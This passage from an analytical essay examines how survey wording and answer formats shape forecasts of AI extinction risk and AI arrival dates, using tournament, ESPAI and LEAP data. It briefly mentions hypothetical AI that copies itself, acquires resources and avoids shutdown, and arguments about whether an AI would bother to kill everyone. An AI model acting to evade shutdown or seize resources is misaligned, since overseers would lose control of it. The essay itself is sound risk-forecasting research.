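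But spelling out a path to catastrophe can also inflate estimates through the unpacking effect. A step in the middle of a story rarely seems absurd, so someone who would call AI catastrophe a one-in-a-million event if asked directly may be unwilling to give any single step a tiny probability.

The same habit can cause both errors. Suppose people answer six questions in a row, each time giving 20% of the weight to "fifty-fifty" and 80% to what they believe.

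| | Belief about each step | Product of the beliefs | Answer for each step | Product of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 90% | 53% | 82% | 30% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 0.0001% | 18% | 0.0034% |

The worried person's total falls by almost half, while the sceptic's becomes 34 times too high. A long chain can therefore bring the estimates of people with opposite views closer together, and some of their apparent agreement would be an artifact of the chain.

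Something like this may have happened in the tournament. One participant recalled that about an eighth of their group had copied Carlsmith's argument and put in their own numbers. The participant suspected that this method tends to give answers of around 5% because people can't imagine each step properly and drift towards 50%. Multiplying six answers of 50% gives 1.6%, and multiplying six answers of 61% gives about the same result as Carlsmith's.

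### The parts and the whole in forecasts of arrival

We can also use the tournament's figures to compare a forecast built from parts with a direct one, although for the arrival of transformative AI and not for extinction. In 2023, researchers at Epoch, which studies AI trends, published the Direct Approach, a model that estimates when transformative AI will arrive. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the model's results when tournament forecasts replace some of Epoch's assumptions.

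| Transformative AI by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the group's forecasts as inputs | 53% | 65% |
| Direct answer in the later survey | 3.75% | 16% |

The superforecasters' forecasts imply a 53% chance in Epoch's model, 14 times their direct answer. A model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra gives about 35% with the superforecasters' inputs. The two groups are also much closer in Epoch's model. The experts' odds are 1.6 times the superforecasters' there, compared with 4.9 times in the direct answers.

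The way the organisers asked does not explain all of this. The forecasters supplied only some of the numbers, and the link between computing power and transformative AI came from the model. A superforecaster could accept every trend and still doubt that more computing power will be enough to produce transformative AI, or that powerful AI would make the economy grow by 15% in a year. Using the same model for both groups hides any disagreement about those points. Carlsmith's six premises don't have this weakness, because anyone using them has to estimate those points too.

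Estimates of whether advanced AI will arrive also differ between questions. Superforecasters gave AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050 when Bostrom was to judge whether it had arrived, but only 13% by 2070 in the later survey, which began the month ChatGPT came out. The later survey used a stricter definition, under which AI had to fully replace human labour or change the world as much as that would. When people are asked to assume that "advanced AI" arrives, the definition determines how extreme a world they have to imagine, so their risk estimates will depend on it too.

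### An assumption in brackets

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Greg Kestin and Nate Soares took ESPAI's general question and added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was the main speaker at the event, which was about his book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

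The assumption that AI development will be "largely unimpeded" excludes a future that many forecasters take seriously. In LEAP's ninth wave, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. One restriction wouldn't necessarily impede the whole industry, but these forecasts suggest that the assumption could easily be wrong.

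The audience's mean before the talk was 50.5%, while the AI researchers' was 16.2%. Suppose both groups held the same beliefs and their answers differed only because the audience's question was conditional. Under the rule, the chance of unimpeded development would have to be about 32% (16.2 ÷ 50.5) if intervention removed the risk completely, and lower if some risk remained. That is possible, but it would be a large effect for one added clause, and the other differences from ESPAI that Kestin and Soares list, such as an audience that chose to come, probably matter too.

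The survey offered seven answer ranges, each with a description, from "under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)" to "above 95% (near certain)". The third was "20–40% (possible but unlikely)", so someone who thinks of extinction as possible but unlikely, and has no number in mind, would find their own words beside 20–40%. The XPT experts' 3%, the superforecasters' 0.38% and one in a million all fall in the first range, which Kestin and Soares counted as 2.5% when they calculated averages.

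The ranges and the assumption were the same both times, so they can't explain how answers changed during the evening. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean rose to 56.9% and the median moved up one range, to 60–80%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 chose a higher range and 6 chose a lower one. Increases were most common among people who had heard little about the subject, 60% of whom chose a higher range. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two chose a lower one.

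Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard an argument for high risk may have felt some pressure to report a high estimate. But even if the talk caused the whole 6.4-point rise, that rise is small compared with the 34-point gap between the audience's estimate before the talk and the AI researchers' estimate.

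## Does it matter whether people are given a year or a probability?

Most of the estimates so far have been probabilities that something happens by a date the researchers chose. They can instead choose the probability and ask for the date. AI researchers have answered questions about the arrival of advanced AI in both formats, and in 2023 those asked for a date expected it in about half as many years as those asked for a probability.

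### One curve, read in two directions

A person's beliefs about when an event will happen can be drawn as a curve showing the probability that it will have happened by each year. This curve can never fall. A fixed-year question asks for the probability by a given year, and a fixed-probability question asks for the year when the curve reaches a given probability, so a consistent person's answers to both must fit the same curve.

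Fixed-year and fixed-probability questions aren't interchangeable when someone thinks the risk will never reach the probability in the question. For example, someone who thinks the risk of extinction from AI will never exceed 2% can answer a fixed-year question about any date. But if researchers ask them when the risk will reach 10%, the only consistent answer is "never".

### Half the time to high-level machine intelligence

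ESPAI, the survey of AI researchers, uses both formats for every question about when AI will reach a milestone. In 2023, a random half of respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability of reaching it within three set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts keeps each respondent on one format throughout to reduce confusion.

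The survey's main milestone is high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, people given probabilities put a 50% chance of reaching it 17 years away, while people given years put it 34 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the survey's most striking change over time, a 13-year fall in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023. The format can't explain the fall, though, since both rounds combined the two formats.

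Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, found a smaller effect in the 2016 round. After allowing for gender, seniority, citations and region, people who were given probabilities expected high-level machine intelligence in about 29% less time than people who were given years. The published standard error implies a range from 1% less to 49% less. The region where people had studied made a larger difference, and those with undergraduate degrees from North America gave dates almost three times as far away as those with undergraduate degrees from Asia.

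In 2022 the fixed-year format again produced later dates. For 2024, Portfolio gives only a combined date, 2042.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows that the two formats can produce very different raw answers. In the 2023 round, people asked for the probability that retail sales jobs would be automated by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among people asked for the year when the probability would reach 50%, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier. The typical answer from the first group would therefore have been unusually cautious in the second.

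### From three answers to a curve

The two groups answer about different points on the curve, so the survey team has to estimate the rest of it before combining them. They use a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%. Two numbers determine each curve: its shape, k, and its scale, θ, which stretches it along the time axis. For each respondent, a computer picks the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

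(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Here t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the three times, p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the respondent's probabilities for those times, and F(t) is the height of the gamma curve at time t. The team then averages everyone's F(t) for each year. The published 50% date is the year this average reaches 50%.

The median answers to the fixed-probability questions about high-level machine intelligence were 5 years for 10%, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years fits them well, reaching the three levels at 4.9, 20 and 53 years. The table compares this curve with the median answers of people who were given years.

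| Years from 2023 | People given probabilities (read off the curve) | People given years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 81% | 50% |

At 20 years, where the fixed-probability figure is itself a median answer, changing the format changes the odds by a factor of 2.3.

A pull towards "fifty-fifty" can't explain the whole pattern. It would lower the 40-year answer from 81%, but it would also raise the 10-year answer above 24%, whereas people who were given years answered 10%. Another possible cause is that a fixed-probability question presupposes that the milestone will eventually be 90% likely. Someone who doubts this can write 2% in the fixed-year format, but in the fixed-probability format can only express the doubt by writing an enormous number of years. A few people evidently did, because the mean answer for the 90% date was 457,000 years. Other doubters may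 have accepted the premise and given an ordinary date.

Adamczewski points out that a gamma curve is set by only two numbers, so it cannot pass through every set of three points, and that the worst fits match two answers and ignore the third. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. This error looks small when measured by squared differences, because it is less than ten percentage points, but the odds are off by a factor of several hundred. Adamczewski also tried curves that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast barely changed.

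The same method would distort estimates of extinction much more. Probabilities of 1% and 0.01% differ by less than one percentage point, so a fit based on squared differences would hardly distinguish them. Every gamma curve also approaches 100% over time, so the method would treat every respondent as believing that AI will eventually cause extinction.

The survey team gives the two formats equal weight because it doesn't know which is more accurate. In the 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues call the formats "logically equivalent" and cite two sources that documented differences between them, a 2013 conference paper by Tidwell, Wallsten and Moore and a 2016 article by Wallsten and colleagues in *Decision*. Grace's team found no clear guidance in either source on which format to prefer. Surveys about human-level AI that were recent at the time had used fixed probabilities, while psychologists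 who study forecasting had mostly used fixed years.

Averaging the results from the two formats is reasonable when nobody knows which format is better, and using the same mixture every time allows fair comparisons between survey rounds. But averaging cancels the error only if the truth lies between the two results. If one format is accurate and the other is biased, the average keeps part of the bias.

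### Every task or every occupation

Changing the wording in the same surveys has a much larger effect. Some respondents get a question about the full automation of labour, defined as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so this date should be no later than the one for high-level machine intelligence. But the forecast date has been decades later in all four rounds, as these 50% dates show (from Grace and colleagues and, for 2024, Portfolio).

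| Round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Curve fitting may exaggerate the gap. In 2023, people who were given years answered questions about occupations only up to 50 years ahead, and their median probability for that date was 10%. Their 50% dates therefore depend heavily on the shape of the gamma curve beyond their last answer. Adamczewski's version of the survey team's method gives an 80% date of 2843, but when people were asked directly for the 90% date, their median answer was 100 years.

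However, the raw answers also show a large gap between tasks and occupations. People who were given probabilities put the 50% date 20 years away for tasks and 70 years away for occupations. People who were given 20 years answered 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations, a 21-fold difference in odds. By comparison, the change of format made a 2.3-fold difference in the odds for tasks at 20 years (50% versus 30%).

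Grace and colleagues say the gap would be a framing effect "insofar as" the two questions refer to the same event, but they aren't sure respondents understood them that way. People may think of an occupation as more than a collection of tasks. In tests of the questions, some people seemed to include physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, even though both questions tell them to consider only whether automation is feasible.

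*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted, misreads the question about full automation of labour. It describes full automation as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability, but the question does not require deployment. If many respondents misread it the same way, they were forecasting a later event, and that explains much of the gap, rather than the elicitation method.

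Another difference is that only the task question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. That alone is very unlikely to explain the gap. Someone who gives tasks a 30% chance within 20 years under this assumption could give occupations a chance as low as 2% only if they thought science had at most a 7% chance of avoiding such a disruption (2 ÷ 30).

The questions that come before the one about occupations may matter more. Respondents first say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated and say when machines could do it. So just before the main question, they have thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate. This resembles the unpacking effect, except that the details here are obstacles, so they lead respondents to give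 later dates.

### Extinction by a date, or with no date

Extinction questions nearly always ask for a probability, either by a given date or with no date. ESPAI's milestone questions either give a year and ask for a probability or give a probability and ask for a year, but its extinction questions don't come in both formats. The published results from ESPAI, the tournament and LEAP include no question asking for the year by which the risk of extinction reaches a given level, so none of the three shows how much that format changes extinction estimates.

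The milestone results give some idea of how large the effect on extinction estimates could be. If the fixed-probability format halved the time until people's dates for extinction, as it did for high-level machine intelligence in 2023, their estimate of the risk by 2100, about 78 years after the tournament, would equal the fixed-year estimate for 2178. If the yearly risk after 2100 also stayed at the average for 2051 to 2100, the experts' estimate for 2100 would rise from 3% to about 6%, and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to about 0.9%. This is only an illustration, because the milestone answers were mostly between 10% and 90%, and people may answer very differently when the probability is 1% or less.

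There is better evidence on a related question, whether people change their answer when the period gets longer or shorter. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median answer to the general extinction question was 5% with or without the 100-year limit. The mean was 1.8 percentage points lower with the limit, but the published standard deviations imply that a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

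Identical medians don't prove that people ignored the time limit, though they may have. Someone who expects machines to outperform humans at every task by mid-century could reasonably think that nearly all the danger falls within 100 years. Because so many people give round numbers, the median can also stay at 5% while other answers change. Asking one random group about the next ten years would be more informative, since few people would expect most of the long-run risk to fall within a decade.

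To compare a 100-year estimate with one for 2100, we need an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. The simplest is that it is the same every year. If P is the probability over 100 years, the probability over T years is:

1 − (1 − P)^(T/100)

If the yearly risk is constant, a 5% probability of extinction within 100 years implies a risk of about 0.05% per year, or about 3.9% over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100. The probability by 2100 would be closer to 5% if most of the danger comes early, and could be close to zero if most of it comes after 2100.

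### Three dates in the tournament

The table compares the tournament's median estimates for extinction from AI with those a constant yearly risk would give. That risk starts in October 2022, when forecasting closed, and reaches the same total by 2100.

| Extinction by | Superforecasters | Constant risk | AI experts | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.32% |
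| 2050 | 0.03% | 0.14% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 0.38% | 3% | 3% |

Both groups took the date into account. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 150 times their estimate for 2030, and the superforecasters' was 3,800 times theirs. Both groups thought the yearly risk before 2030 was much lower than the average through 2100, by a factor of 16 for the experts and 400 for the superforecasters.

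For the years after 2030, the typical expert apparently expected the risk to be highest before 2050, while the typical superforecaster expected it to be highest later. The experts' medians imply an average risk of about 0.054% a year from 2031 to 2050 and 0.038% a year in the second half of the century. The superforecasters' medians imply 0.0015% a year in the first period and 0.007% in the second. Estimates for a single date would not show this difference in timing.

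The tournament might make people look more sensitive to dates than they would otherwise be. Someone who answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100 can see that a later date needs a higher number. In ESPAI, each respondent saw the question either with or without the 100-year limit, so nothing drew attention to the period. If the tournament's organisers had given each participant only one date, the answers for different dates might have been closer together.

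Assuming rapid AI progress, LEAP's experts put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. A constant yearly risk from mid-2026 that added up to 10% by 2100 would give about 0.65% by 2030 and 3.4% by 2050, so the experts placed more of the risk in the near future. The assumption of rapid progress encourages this, because it places very powerful AI before the end of 2030.

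### A conversion that uses both formats

LEAP's forecasts of a major harm event seem to use both formats. The experts gave a 62% chance that the event happens by 2050, which is a probability for a fixed year. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports a 25% chance that the event comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035, if it happens at all. These dates look like answers to questions that fixed the probability and asked for a year.

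Multiplying these gives the unconditional probability for each earlier date. For 2035 it is 0.62 × 0.5, or 31%, and for 2031 it is 0.62 × 0.25, or about 16%. The superforecasters gave 70% by 2050 and the same conditional dates, so their figures are 35% for 2035 and about 18% for 2031.

Like the earlier calculations from medians, this result is approximate. It would be exact if ranking the experts from highest to lowest probability gave the same order as ranking them from earliest to latest expected date. The calculation assumes that "if it happens" means by 2050. If it means at any time, the chance that the event ever happens is at least 62%, so 31% is the lowest figure for 2035 that fits the experts' answers.

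The result is close to what a constant annual risk would give. A risk of about 4% a year from mid-2026 gives a cumulative probability of 31% by the end of 2035 and 62% by the end of 2050. For 2031, the same annual risk gives 19%, a little above the 16% from the experts' answers. The experts seem to have treated this event much like a serious industrial accident, which could happen in any year, whereas the tournament's forecasters expected almost no risk of extinction until AI became much more powerful.

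## How much of the gap between experts and superforecasters comes from the way they were asked?

The tournament's experts and superforecasters all answered in percentages. If that format had raised everyone's odds tenfold, both medians would be too high, but the experts' odds would still be about eight times the superforecasters'. A format can create a gap between two groups with the same beliefs only if it affects one group more than the other.

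A simple equation shows how different the groups would have to be:

log-odds(answer) = a + b × log-odds(belief)

Changing a multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, while changing b stretches or squeezes the distances between answers. If b is 0.5, two people whose beliefs are two orders of magnitude apart give answers only one order apart. Someone who reports their belief exactly has an a of 0 and a b of 1. Each group can have its own a and b, and nobody seems to have measured either number for the tournament's participants.

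The equation also assumes that people have a belief to report, which is more plausible for the tournament's participants than for the public.

### Three worked cases

Suppose both groups hold the same belief and b is 1 for everyone, so the whole gap of 0.91 orders of magnitude comes from a difference in a. The public's median fell by 5.9 orders between the percentage survey and the survey with odds and rare examples. If the percentage format inflates each group's answers by some fraction of those 5.9 orders, the fraction for experts needs to be only about 15 percentage points higher than the fraction for superforecasters (0.91 ÷ 5.9). For example, the format might raise experts' answers by 20% of the 5.9 orders and superforecasters' by 4.6%. A shared belief of 0.2% would then be reported as 3% by experts and 0.38% by superforecasters.

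It is plausible that the percentage format raised experts' estimates more than superforecasters', since superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. The size of that difference is harder to judge. The public's answers in the two formats were 5.9 orders of magnitude apart, but any belief the public held could lie between them, so percentages may account for only part of that distance. If they accounted for half, the shares of this effect present in the experts' and superforecasters' estimates would have to differ by 31 percentage points to explain the gap between the two groups.

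A small pull towards "fifty-fifty", stronger among experts, could also produce the gap. If both groups believe the risk is 0.1% but answer with a weighted average of that belief and 50%, experts who give the 50% a weight of 5.8% will answer 3%, and superforecasters who give it a weight of 0.56% will answer 0.38%.

But the tournament's earlier dates count against this explanation. The experts' median for 2030 was 0.02%, so the weight could be at most 0.04%. The pull on the typical expert would therefore have had to be about 145 times as strong for 2100 as for 2030. The pull could grow as people become less sure, but then the weight would partly reflect a real opinion about how uncertain the distant future is.

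A format can also make disagreement look smaller than it is. If b is 0.5 for both groups, the format halves the true gap, which would be 1.82 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 66 in odds. If a is also 0, the experts' answer of 3% would come from a belief of about 0.1%, and the superforecasters' answer of 0.38% from a belief of about one in 69,000. An equal pull towards fifty-fifty has a similar effect. If both groups' answers gave fifty-fifty a weight of 0.5%, the experts' belief would be about 2.8% and the superforecasters' about 0.13%, and the odds would differ by a factor of about 22.

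These calculations show what could have happened. They are not evidence that any of it did.

### Nearly the same ratio for nuclear war

If experts tend to give higher probabilities than superforecasters for any remote danger, their estimates should be higher by a similar factor for risks other than AI. This is true of nuclear war, where the experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.55%, 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI, the experts' median was 7.9 times as high.

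Experts and superforecasters nearly agree on the risk from AI relative to the risk from nuclear war. The AI experts' estimate for AI was 5.5 times the nuclear experts' estimate for nuclear war, and the superforecasters' estimate for AI was 5.1 times their own estimate for nuclear war. If the whole gap between the groups' nuclear estimates came from differences in how they use small numbers, those differences would also explain about 96% of the AI gap on the log-odds scale.

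But general pessimism would produce the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this might reflect a belief about how fragile the world is, or about whether regulators usually respond well to danger. Someone who thinks civilisation is fragile should give higher estimates for every risk, whatever the format.

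Recruitment may have brought such people into one group. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But the commenter was surprised by the experts' high estimate for nuclear war. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose book *The Precipice* is about existential risk, had put the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1% over a century. The experts' median for extinction, a narrower outcome, was 5.5 times as high. So they hadn't simply repeated a figure well known in the movement, which makes a habit of writing larger percentages a slightly more plausible explanation.

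### One number that fits most of the answers

If the groups differ in b, so that experts squeeze their answers towards 50% and superforecasters don't, they should be very far apart on extremely unlikely events and closer on moderately unlikely ones. On events more likely than not, the experts should give lower answers than the superforecasters.

Suppose both groups have the same beliefs, superforecasters report theirs exactly, and a is 0 for experts. An expert who believes 0.38% will answer 3% if b is 0.62. The table applies that value of b, which was chosen only to fit the AI extinction by 2100 question, to the tournament's other medians.

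| Question | Superforecasters | Predicted for experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.018% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.63% | 1.1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.32% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 4.5% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Nuclear extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 1.1% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 5.4% | 6% |
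| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 19% | 20% |
| AGI exists by 2050 | 20.5% | 30% | 46% |
| AGI exists by 2100 | 75% | 67% | 86% |

For the eight questions about harm, every fitted prediction is within about a factor of two of the experts' answer, even though the superforecasters' answers range from one in a million to 9%. A constant difference in *a* fits much worse. Multiplying the superforecasters' odds by 8.1 gives 0.0008% for AI extinction by 2030, compared with the experts' 0.02%, and about 45% for catastrophe from any cause, compared with their 20%.

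On LEAP's question about a major harm event by 2050, superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts, reversing the usual order as predicted. The superforecasters gave 70%, which implies 63% for experts, and the experts gave 62%. LEAP's respondents were different people answering four years later, so the close match may be luck.

However, this pattern could come from real beliefs. Someone who is less sure how the world works should have less extreme beliefs, and their answers will look just like those of someone who has extreme beliefs but reports less extreme numbers. The groups also expect AGI to arrive at different times, which would make the gap largest for the nearest date whatever the answer format.

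The answers to the two AGI questions fit badly with the idea that experts squeezed their probabilities towards 50%. If they had, they should have given AGI by 2100 a lower probability than the superforecasters' 75%, but they gave it 86%. Although that figure comes from only about a dozen people, it suggests that the groups disagreed about AI itself as well as expressing small probabilities differently.

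The order of the estimates also suggests that the groups hold different beliefs. Two groups with the same beliefs should rank events in the same order, provided each always gives higher numbers to events it considers more likely. Superforecasters rated extinction from AI by 2050 as less likely than extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 (0.03% against 0.074%). Among specialists, the AI estimate was higher (1.1% against 0.55%). This comparison is imperfect because the specialist estimates came from separate groups, AI experts and nuclear experts, who may use small numbers differently.

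### What survived months of argument

The gap persisted through four months of discussion, which is some evidence that it was real. If the groups had disagreed only about which number means "very unlikely", they would probably have noticed once they read each other's reasons. The scoring also rewarded them for learning how other people answered, though Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI still overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

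However, everyone used percentages throughout, so the discussion didn't test the effect of the answer format. It was also less intense than one might expect over four months. In comments below the institute's announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and never getting to know their team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted calls to dig into disagreements, because comment threads didn't seem suited to such complex topics. By the end, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters had dropped out.

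The adversarial collaboration provides better evidence. Its sceptical and concerned participants worked from agreed definitions, yet their final estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 still differed by about 20 percentage points. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood each other's arguments. He saw no sign that they would have agreed after a thousand hours.

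The gap is also hard to blame on a habit of squeezing probabilities toward 50%, given the two groups' answers to another question. The institute asked for the chance that, by 2100, AI will exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics gave 90% and the concerned group gave 88%. Turning the sceptics' 0.12% for existential catastrophe into the concerned group's 20% would require a b of about 0.21. The same b would turn the sceptics' 90% into 61%, far below the concerned group's 88%.

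The sceptics' small estimates also seem at least partly meaningful. They thought there was about a 1% chance that, by 2030, an independent evaluator would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and that finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. These figures are consistent, because a 1% chance of a 1% risk contributes 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of the 0.1% total. Many other combinations would also be consistent, but people who wrote 0.1% only to mean "tiny" might not have been able to say how much a particular finding would change it.

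The reasons that participants gave match the direction of their estimates. In the tournament, for example, people with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be logistically very hard, and that an AI would have little incentive to go to the trouble of reaching millions of people in remote places. Believing this should lower an estimate of extinction more than an estimate of catastrophe, and the superforecasters did give a much lower probability for extinction by 2050 than for catastrophe. But the argument doesn't imply a particular number, since someone could use it to defend 0.38% or a figure a hundred times smaller.

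Experts and superforecasters were roughly equally accurate on the 38 short-range questions. Many of these questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If experts had greatly inflated small probabilities, they should have done worse than the superforecasters.

Such a test can catch someone who writes 20% when they believe 1%, but it is little help in detecting smaller errors. With a squared-error score, for example, a forecast of 3% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0009, and a forecast of 0.38% scores 0.00001. With only 38 questions, other errors would easily hide a difference that small.

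### What the Unjournal evaluation asked

The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, had two anonymous evaluators review the tournament report in 2024. It later used Claude, a language model, to compare their suggestions with the version of the paper published in 2025. The result, *Deep Analysis*, quotes The Unjournal's evaluation summary. The Unjournal warns that Claude or the evaluators may have made mistakes.

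According to *Deep Analysis*, the summary criticised the lack of training for participants and raised the question of which methods are best for forecasting such rare events. It also raised the possibility that participants had anchored on the earlier forecasts the organisers showed them.

How these earlier forecasts affected the gap depends on how much each group relied on them. If both groups gave them the same weight, the forecasts would have pulled their answers together and hidden some of the disagreement. For example, if both groups put 30% of the weight on the displayed figure and 70% on their own view (b = 0.7), measured in log-odds, their own odds would differ by a factor of 20 instead of 8.1.

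A gap could have appeared if experts gave the displayed forecast more weight than superforecasters did. Suppose that forecast was 10%, both groups believed 0.38%, and the superforecasters ignored the display. To reach 3%, the experts would have had to give the displayed forecast 62% of the weight. That seems too much for specialists, many of whom probably already knew the published estimates and had their own opinions of them.

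The lack of training changed the gap only if it affected one group more than the other. Superforecasters had more experience stating probabilities, so training might have helped the experts more. But training didn't remove the effect of the answer scale among the clinicians in Slovic and colleagues' study, so it might not have removed a format effect here either.

*Deep Analysis* also quotes a passage from the 2025 paper in which Karger and colleagues write that it may have been a mistake not to guarantee participants' anonymity after the first stage, because people find it harder to change their minds once they have taken a public position. Some experts and superforecasters may therefore have kept their original numbers even though their private views had changed. This weakens the argument that a gap that remains after debate must reflect a difference in belief.

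### How far the gap depends on the summary

The evaluation summary also criticised the tournament's confidence intervals and its methods of combining forecasts. Both matter here because forecasts varied so much within each group.

Grilo converted 163 forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100, made by superforecasters and experts of all kinds, into yearly risks. Converted back to risks by 2100, the middle 90% of nonzero forecasts ran from about one in a million to 37%. The top of that range is about 400,000 times the bottom, while the expert and superforecaster medians differ by a factor of 7.9.

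The two groups' estimates also overlap. In the tournament's data, two of the 29 AI experts gave far lower estimates than the others, whose answers ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Some experts were therefore less worried than the typical superforecaster. A modest change in who took part could also have moved the median noticeably.

The estimates vary so widely that the method of averaging makes a large difference. In Grilo's pooled data, again without zeros, the median yearly risk was 0.0129%, the mean was 0.120%, and the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, was 0.0055%. The ratio of the highest to the lowest is about 22, nearly three times the ratio between the two groups' medians.

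The highest yearly risk in the data corresponds to a 92% chance of extinction by 2100. One such answer would add about one percentage point to the mean of the 88 superforecasters, which is almost three times their median, and about 3.2 points to the mean of the 29 AI experts.

Answers of exactly 0 have the most effect on averages of log-odds, and six of the seven people who gave them were superforecasters. Grilo left the zeros out of the averages, reasoning that nobody can be infinitely confident of survival, but supposed that the forecasters had meant "astronomically low". Replacing the zeros with one in a billion or with one in a quadrillion seems equally reasonable, but the second choice lowers the superforecasters' average by 0.41 orders of magnitude more (6 answers × 6 orders ÷ 88 people), which is nearly half the gap between the medians.

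The median is the same with either replacement, so 0.38% and 3% remain the best figures to compare. But the ratio of the expert figure to the superforecaster figure depends on which participants are included. It was only 2.7 among those who were best at predicting other people's answers, though the expert figure came from five people. The ratio was 8.9 among those who answered the later survey about advanced AI.

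The Forecasting Research Institute's confidence intervals can make its medians look more certain than they are. One reader of its announcement noted that, for extinction from any cause, the top of the 95% interval was only two to five times the bottom, depending on the group. Another reader replied that these intervals describe uncertainty about the median answer, not each forecaster's own uncertainty, and suggested that rounding could make them narrower. If many people near the middle choose the same round number, the median will hardly change from one sample to another, even when opinions differ widely. These intervals also can't show an error that the answer format causes in everyone's answers.

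### How much could the format explain?

Two other studies give a rough sense of how differently experts and superforecasters might respond to a format.

In Slovic and Monahan's study of violence risk, changing the scale lowered the odds implied by the mean estimate by 0.76 orders of magnitude for students and 0.47 for clinicians, a difference of 0.29. If the percentage format affected experts' estimates more than superforecasters' by the same amount, it would explain about a third of the gap between the two groups.

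Question format also affects AI researchers' answers. Grace and colleagues found format effects in every prediction question of the 2016 survey and in pilot studies. In the 2023 round, the estimated odds of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years differed by a factor of 2.3, or 0.37 orders of magnitude, depending on whether respondents gave probabilities for fixed years or years for fixed probabilities. If the percentage format had raised the experts' extinction estimates by that much and had no effect on the superforecasters, it would explain about 40% of the gap.

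A reasonable range for the share of the gap that the format created is therefore from nothing to about 40%. At the upper end, the experts' odds would still be about 3.5 times the superforecasters' in a format that affected both groups equally. This is a judgment based on indirect evidence, and it depends on three assumptions:

- Experts and superforecasters differ in their response to a format about as much as clinicians and students do, or less.
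- The difference is about as large for probabilities near 1% as it was in those studies, where most answers were between 10% and 50%.
- The format didn't squeeze both groups' answers together.

The second assumption is the weakest. The magnifying-glass scale moved the sextuplets estimate by three orders of magnitude, so format effects can be much larger when probabilities are small. If the tournament's format could shift answers that much, it would produce the whole gap if the share of this effect present in experts' answers were only 30 percentage points higher than in superforecasters' answers. Greater sensitivity to format among experts would also produce the close match between the AI and nuclear ratios. The format could therefore explain more than 40% of the gap, although the answers about AGI and the results of the adversarial collaboration make it unlikely that it explains all of it.

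If the third assumption is wrong, the true disagreement could be larger than the tournament's figures suggest. There is no good basis for setting an upper limit on it, because none of these studies measured how much the format compresses the probabilities that experts and superforecasters report for very unlikely events.

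## How can extinction questions be asked so that format effects show?

Researchers can judge a way of asking a question by whether it makes people's answers consistent or accurate. Accuracy is the better test because consistent answers can still be wrong, but researchers can measure accuracy only for events with known frequencies.

### Methods tested on events with known frequencies

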